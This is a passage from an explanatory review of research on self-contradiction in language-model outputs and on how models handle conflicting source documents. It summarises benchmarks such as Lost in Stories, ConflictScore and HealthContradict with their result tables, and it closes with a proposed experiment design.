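In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in finished texts. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then picked out passages that seemed likely to conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the text behind each error it reported. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

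| Model | Average length in words | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.528 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.300 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 3.664 | 0.20 |

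GPT-5 and GPT-4o made equally few errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long, so it made fewer errors per word. Counting errors only per story would hide this difference.

Li and colleagues also counted errors that are not self-contradictions in the sense used here, such as abandoned plot lines, changes of tone, and objects that don't belong in the setting, like an iPhone in Victorian London. The category closest to self-contradiction covers names, appearances and quantities. In one example, a patient's file gives the name Michael Johnson and the patient's identity card gives Robert Wilson, although a crime story could include that mismatch deliberately. GPT-5 made 0.061 errors in this category per 10,000 words, and LongAlign made 1.720.

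These rates are far below the one for elicited sentences. At 20 words per sentence, 10,000 words contain 500 sentences, and 17.7% of those is about 88. Newer models account for some of the gap, and fiction is easier in one respect, because its author only has to remember invented facts, not know real ones. But most of the gap probably arises because the second elicited sentence was written separately. The crowdworkers' rate for explanations by T5 and LED is in between. If those explanations averaged 50 words, 5.2% of them would be about ten self-contradictions per 10,000 words.

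Errors grew roughly in proportion to length, but the number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows faster. A text with n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 10 statements to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the errors. Perhaps most statements can conflict with only a few others, or o4-mini missed contradictions between distant passages.

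Li and colleagues found that most models made more errors per word when the prompt gave only a minimal plot than when it supplied an opening, an outline or an ending, so extra material did not generally make the stories less consistent. However, the prompts also differed in other ways, and none supplied sources that disagreed. They also found that errors tended to occur in passages with high entropy.

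### Locating a contradiction

Checking a text for self-contradiction is harder than checking a sentence against an article, because each of the conflicting statements may look fine alone. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B on 449 documents that each had one labelled inconsistent sentence and 442 consistent documents. The documents averaged about 38 sentences. The models had to decide whether a document contradicted itself and list the sentences responsible.

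An earlier measure gave full credit whenever the model's list included the labelled sentence, so a model could score perfectly by listing the whole document. Tan and colleagues added precision, which would be 1/38, or 2.6%, if a model listed every sentence in a 38-sentence document. But a contradiction involves two statements and the dataset labels only one, so even a model that quoted just those two would get a precision of 50%.

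They also proposed a method called redact-and-retry. The model lists the inconsistent sentences it finds, software deletes them, and the model rereads the remaining text. These steps repeat until the model finds no more. In a last prompt, the model is asked to drop from its list any sentence that was not really inconsistent, while keeping at least one. The method was the best overall at locating the right sentences, ahead of a single prompt, repeated sampling and self-criticism.

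No method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. Redact-and-retry cannot help here, because it keeps the verdict from the first reading and does not reread a document if the model missed the contradiction. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research in which human readers also struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart. Human labels may therefore understate the rate of contradictions in long answers.

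### Three responses to sources that disagree

Suppose a model receives the Eastmere article, which reports three closures out of twelve, and a second article that reports six. The second article supports the claim that the council closed half of its libraries. The model can report the disagreement, give one number without mentioning the other, or assert both numbers. Only an answer that asserts both contradicts itself, but an answer that gives just one leaves readers unaware that the articles disagree.

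Many checkers accept a statement if any document supports it, so "three" and "six" would both pass. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a metric that keeps the documents separate. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels every document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Let s_i be the number of documents that support claim i and c_i the number that contradict it. For an answer with n claims, the two scores are

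$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0 \text{ and } c_i > 0], \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{s_i + c_i}.$$

CS-C is the share of claims on which the documents conflict, and CS-R is the average share of relevant documents that oppose a claim. Lower is better for both. A document that supports any part of a claim counts as supporting the claim, a rule meant to reward answers that mention both sides.

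In a worked example, the question is whether IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is more secure than IPv4. The model answered that IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure. One document supported this claim and five contradicted it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 5/6 (0.83). After receiving this feedback, the model wrote that IPv6 often has more built-in protection but can expose devices to risk if configured badly.

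Applying the formulas to the two Eastmere articles shows what the metric can and cannot separate.

| Response | Example | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the disagreement, scored as one claim | "One article reports three closures and another reports six." | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two claims | "One article reports three closures." "Another reports six." | 1 | 0.5 |
| Silently chooses a side | "The council closed three libraries." | 1 | 0.5 |
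| Asserts both sides | "The council closed three libraries. It closed six libraries." | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two responses get identical scores, although only one contradicts itself. The best response gets the same bad score if the model that splits the answer separates the two halves. CS-C also misses plain errors that every document contradicts, because the documents do not conflict over them. Such errors add nothing to CS-C, though they raise CS-R.

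The labelling step works well. On 2,293 ready-made claims with known labels, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified conflicts with 98% precision and 90% recall. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors by hand and attributed 28 to faulty reference labels. Another 11 involved a document that contradicted itself, such as an article that suggests cats may read human emotions but concludes that they cannot read minds. Because each test began with a single claim, these results don't measure how well a model splits a longer answer into claims.

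### Reports written from conflicting web pages

Liu and colleagues then had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics, using conflicting web pages. One prompt only asked for a report. The balanced prompt told the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and the detailed prompt added rules, such as attributing information to particular documents.

| Model | Prompt | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
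| GPT-5.4 mini | Plain | 0.513 | 0.146 |
| | Balanced | 0.504 | 0.142 |
| | Detailed | 0.502 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Plain | 0.527 | 0.152 |
| | Balanced | 0.510 | 0.145 |
| | Detailed | 0.512 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain | 0.539 | 0.171 |
| | Balanced | 0.520 | 0.164 |
| | Detailed | 0.558 | 0.185 |

About half of the claims had documents both for and against them, and the prompts hardly changed this. The models may still have followed their instructions, because rules about attribution encourage sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y", which the metric penalises when it splits them. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed prompt was not reliably better. People could read a sample of the reports to check whether they were more balanced than their scores indicate.

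Dividing CS-R by CS-C gives a rough upper limit on the share of relevant documents that oppose a typical disputed claim. For GPT-5.4 mini with the plain prompt, this is 0.146/0.513, or 28%. The models' disputed claims therefore tended to agree with most of the relevant documents. That is reasonable if the documents are independent, but less so if many of them copied the same mistake.

Telling a model about specific conflicts helped more than a general warning. Liu and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, giving the models two answer options and ten search results for each question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% on its first answers, 86.8% with a general warning about conflicts, and 89.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts. Where the metric had detected a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and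 changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models gained 1 to 2.5 percentage points over their first answers.

One of the correct answers that became wrong after the feedback was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model first chose the option that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then switched to saying that chewing gum is illegal, because several authoritative-looking pages stated this. The revised answer was false but agreed with much of the evidence.

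### Following a false document or resisting it

In two studies of false documents, opposite behaviours count as correct. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) required a model to follow the supplied text even when it conflicted with common knowledge. The researchers hid two sentences in 10,000 to a million characters of book text, one stating that a character was vegan and the other that brandade is a fish dish. The model had to name the character who could not eat brandade and cite both sentences. In the contradictory version, the second sentence stated that falafel contains minced lamb.

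| Average across models | True second sentence | False second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| Correct answer with both lines cited | 49.9% | 44.0% |

Models also cited both kinds of line less often in the contradictory version, by 7.4 points for the line about the character and 4.6 points for the line about the food. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most stable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 16 points.

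Banerjee and colleagues conclude that contradiction widens the gap between answering correctly and citing the evidence, but their averages show a slightly smaller gap with false sentences (25.2 points) than with true ones (26.3 points). Among correct answers, the share with complete citations barely changed, from 65% to 64%. The main effect of the false sentences was that models found fewer correct answers. Part of that drop could come from the wording, because only the true sentences attributed the information about the food to a named character.

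In *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, a model scored well if it answered correctly despite being given a false document. The dataset has 920 pairs of web documents, and the two documents in each pair give opposite answers to one of 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Experts supplied the correct answers from scientific evidence. The models could answer only "yes" or "no".

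| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would beat Llama-3.1-8B in every condition with documents. Meditron3-8B, the same model with further medical training, was much better at using correct documents and resisting incorrect ones.

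GPT-4o did better with two opposing documents than with none, whichever came first. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that conflicting documents lowered every model's performance below its level with no documents. For GPT-4o, the benefit of seeing the right document outweighed the harm from the wrong one.

The results for incorrect documents are harder to interpret because models were instructed to answer from the supplied text. GPT-4o's score of 64.5% therefore means that it did not follow the instruction in nearly two thirds of cases. Ignoring an incorrect document is good for a patient's health, but it is also a failure of faithfulness and would count as an error in the falafel test.

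Neither test can detect self-contradiction, because a bare "yes" can't contain one. A bare "yes" also leaves no room to note that sources disagree, so the format of *HealthContradict* forces every model to choose a side.

### Different answers on different days

Reversing the two documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.4 points, so its answer must have changed for at least 123 of the 920 pairs, although each answer was consistent in itself. A chatbot that searches the web may also receive the same pages in a different order on another day, which could change its answer even if the model stays the same.

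Full Fact's 2026 benchmark measured how chatbots' answers to the same question varied. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A chatbot counted as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

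A chatbot that reports three library closures on Sunday and six on Monday fails this test, unless the council closed three more in between, in which case repeating Sunday's answer would be wrong. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and a chatbot that kept repeating it would score well if an evaluator only compared its answers. The evaluator therefore also needs to know when the facts changed.

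Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive civic questions. But several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, which made the answer false for some readers. This matters for how evaluators treat conflicting sources, because a page about Scotland and a page about England can give different rules and both be right. The best answer states where each rule applies, without choosing between them or calling the matter disputed.

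Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Such inconsistency is a serious fault for anyone who relies on the chatbot. But the criterion compares repeated answers, so these failures are not evidence that a model put two incompatible statements into one answer.

### From conflicting evidence to self-contradiction

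None of these studies shows that conflicting evidence makes a model contradict itself more often. The measurements of self-contradiction come from texts written without conflicting sources, and the experiments with conflicting sources measured accuracy, citations or unacknowledged disagreement. The T5 snippet model's self-contradictory explanations don't show this either, because that experiment changed the training data along with the evidence.

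Conflicting documents may cause contradictions within an answer. Hard negatives raised entropy in the NoisyBench experiments, and Li and colleagues found consistency errors where entropy was high. If conflicting documents also make "three" and "six" both likely outputs, a model may write one number early in an explanation and the other later. But it could also follow one document from the first sentence and ignore the other, which would make its answer consistent, though possibly wrong.

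Researchers could test this directly by asking the same model the same question twice, once with documents that agree and once with documents that conflict, and requesting an explanation of several sentences each time. Raters who did not know which documents the model had received would mark self-contradictions separately from wrong verdicts and from statements that the documents disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of self-contradictory explanations, researchers would need about 435 explanations in each condition if they treated the two sets as independent samples. If newer models contradict themselves in only 1% of explanations, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,300 in each condition.
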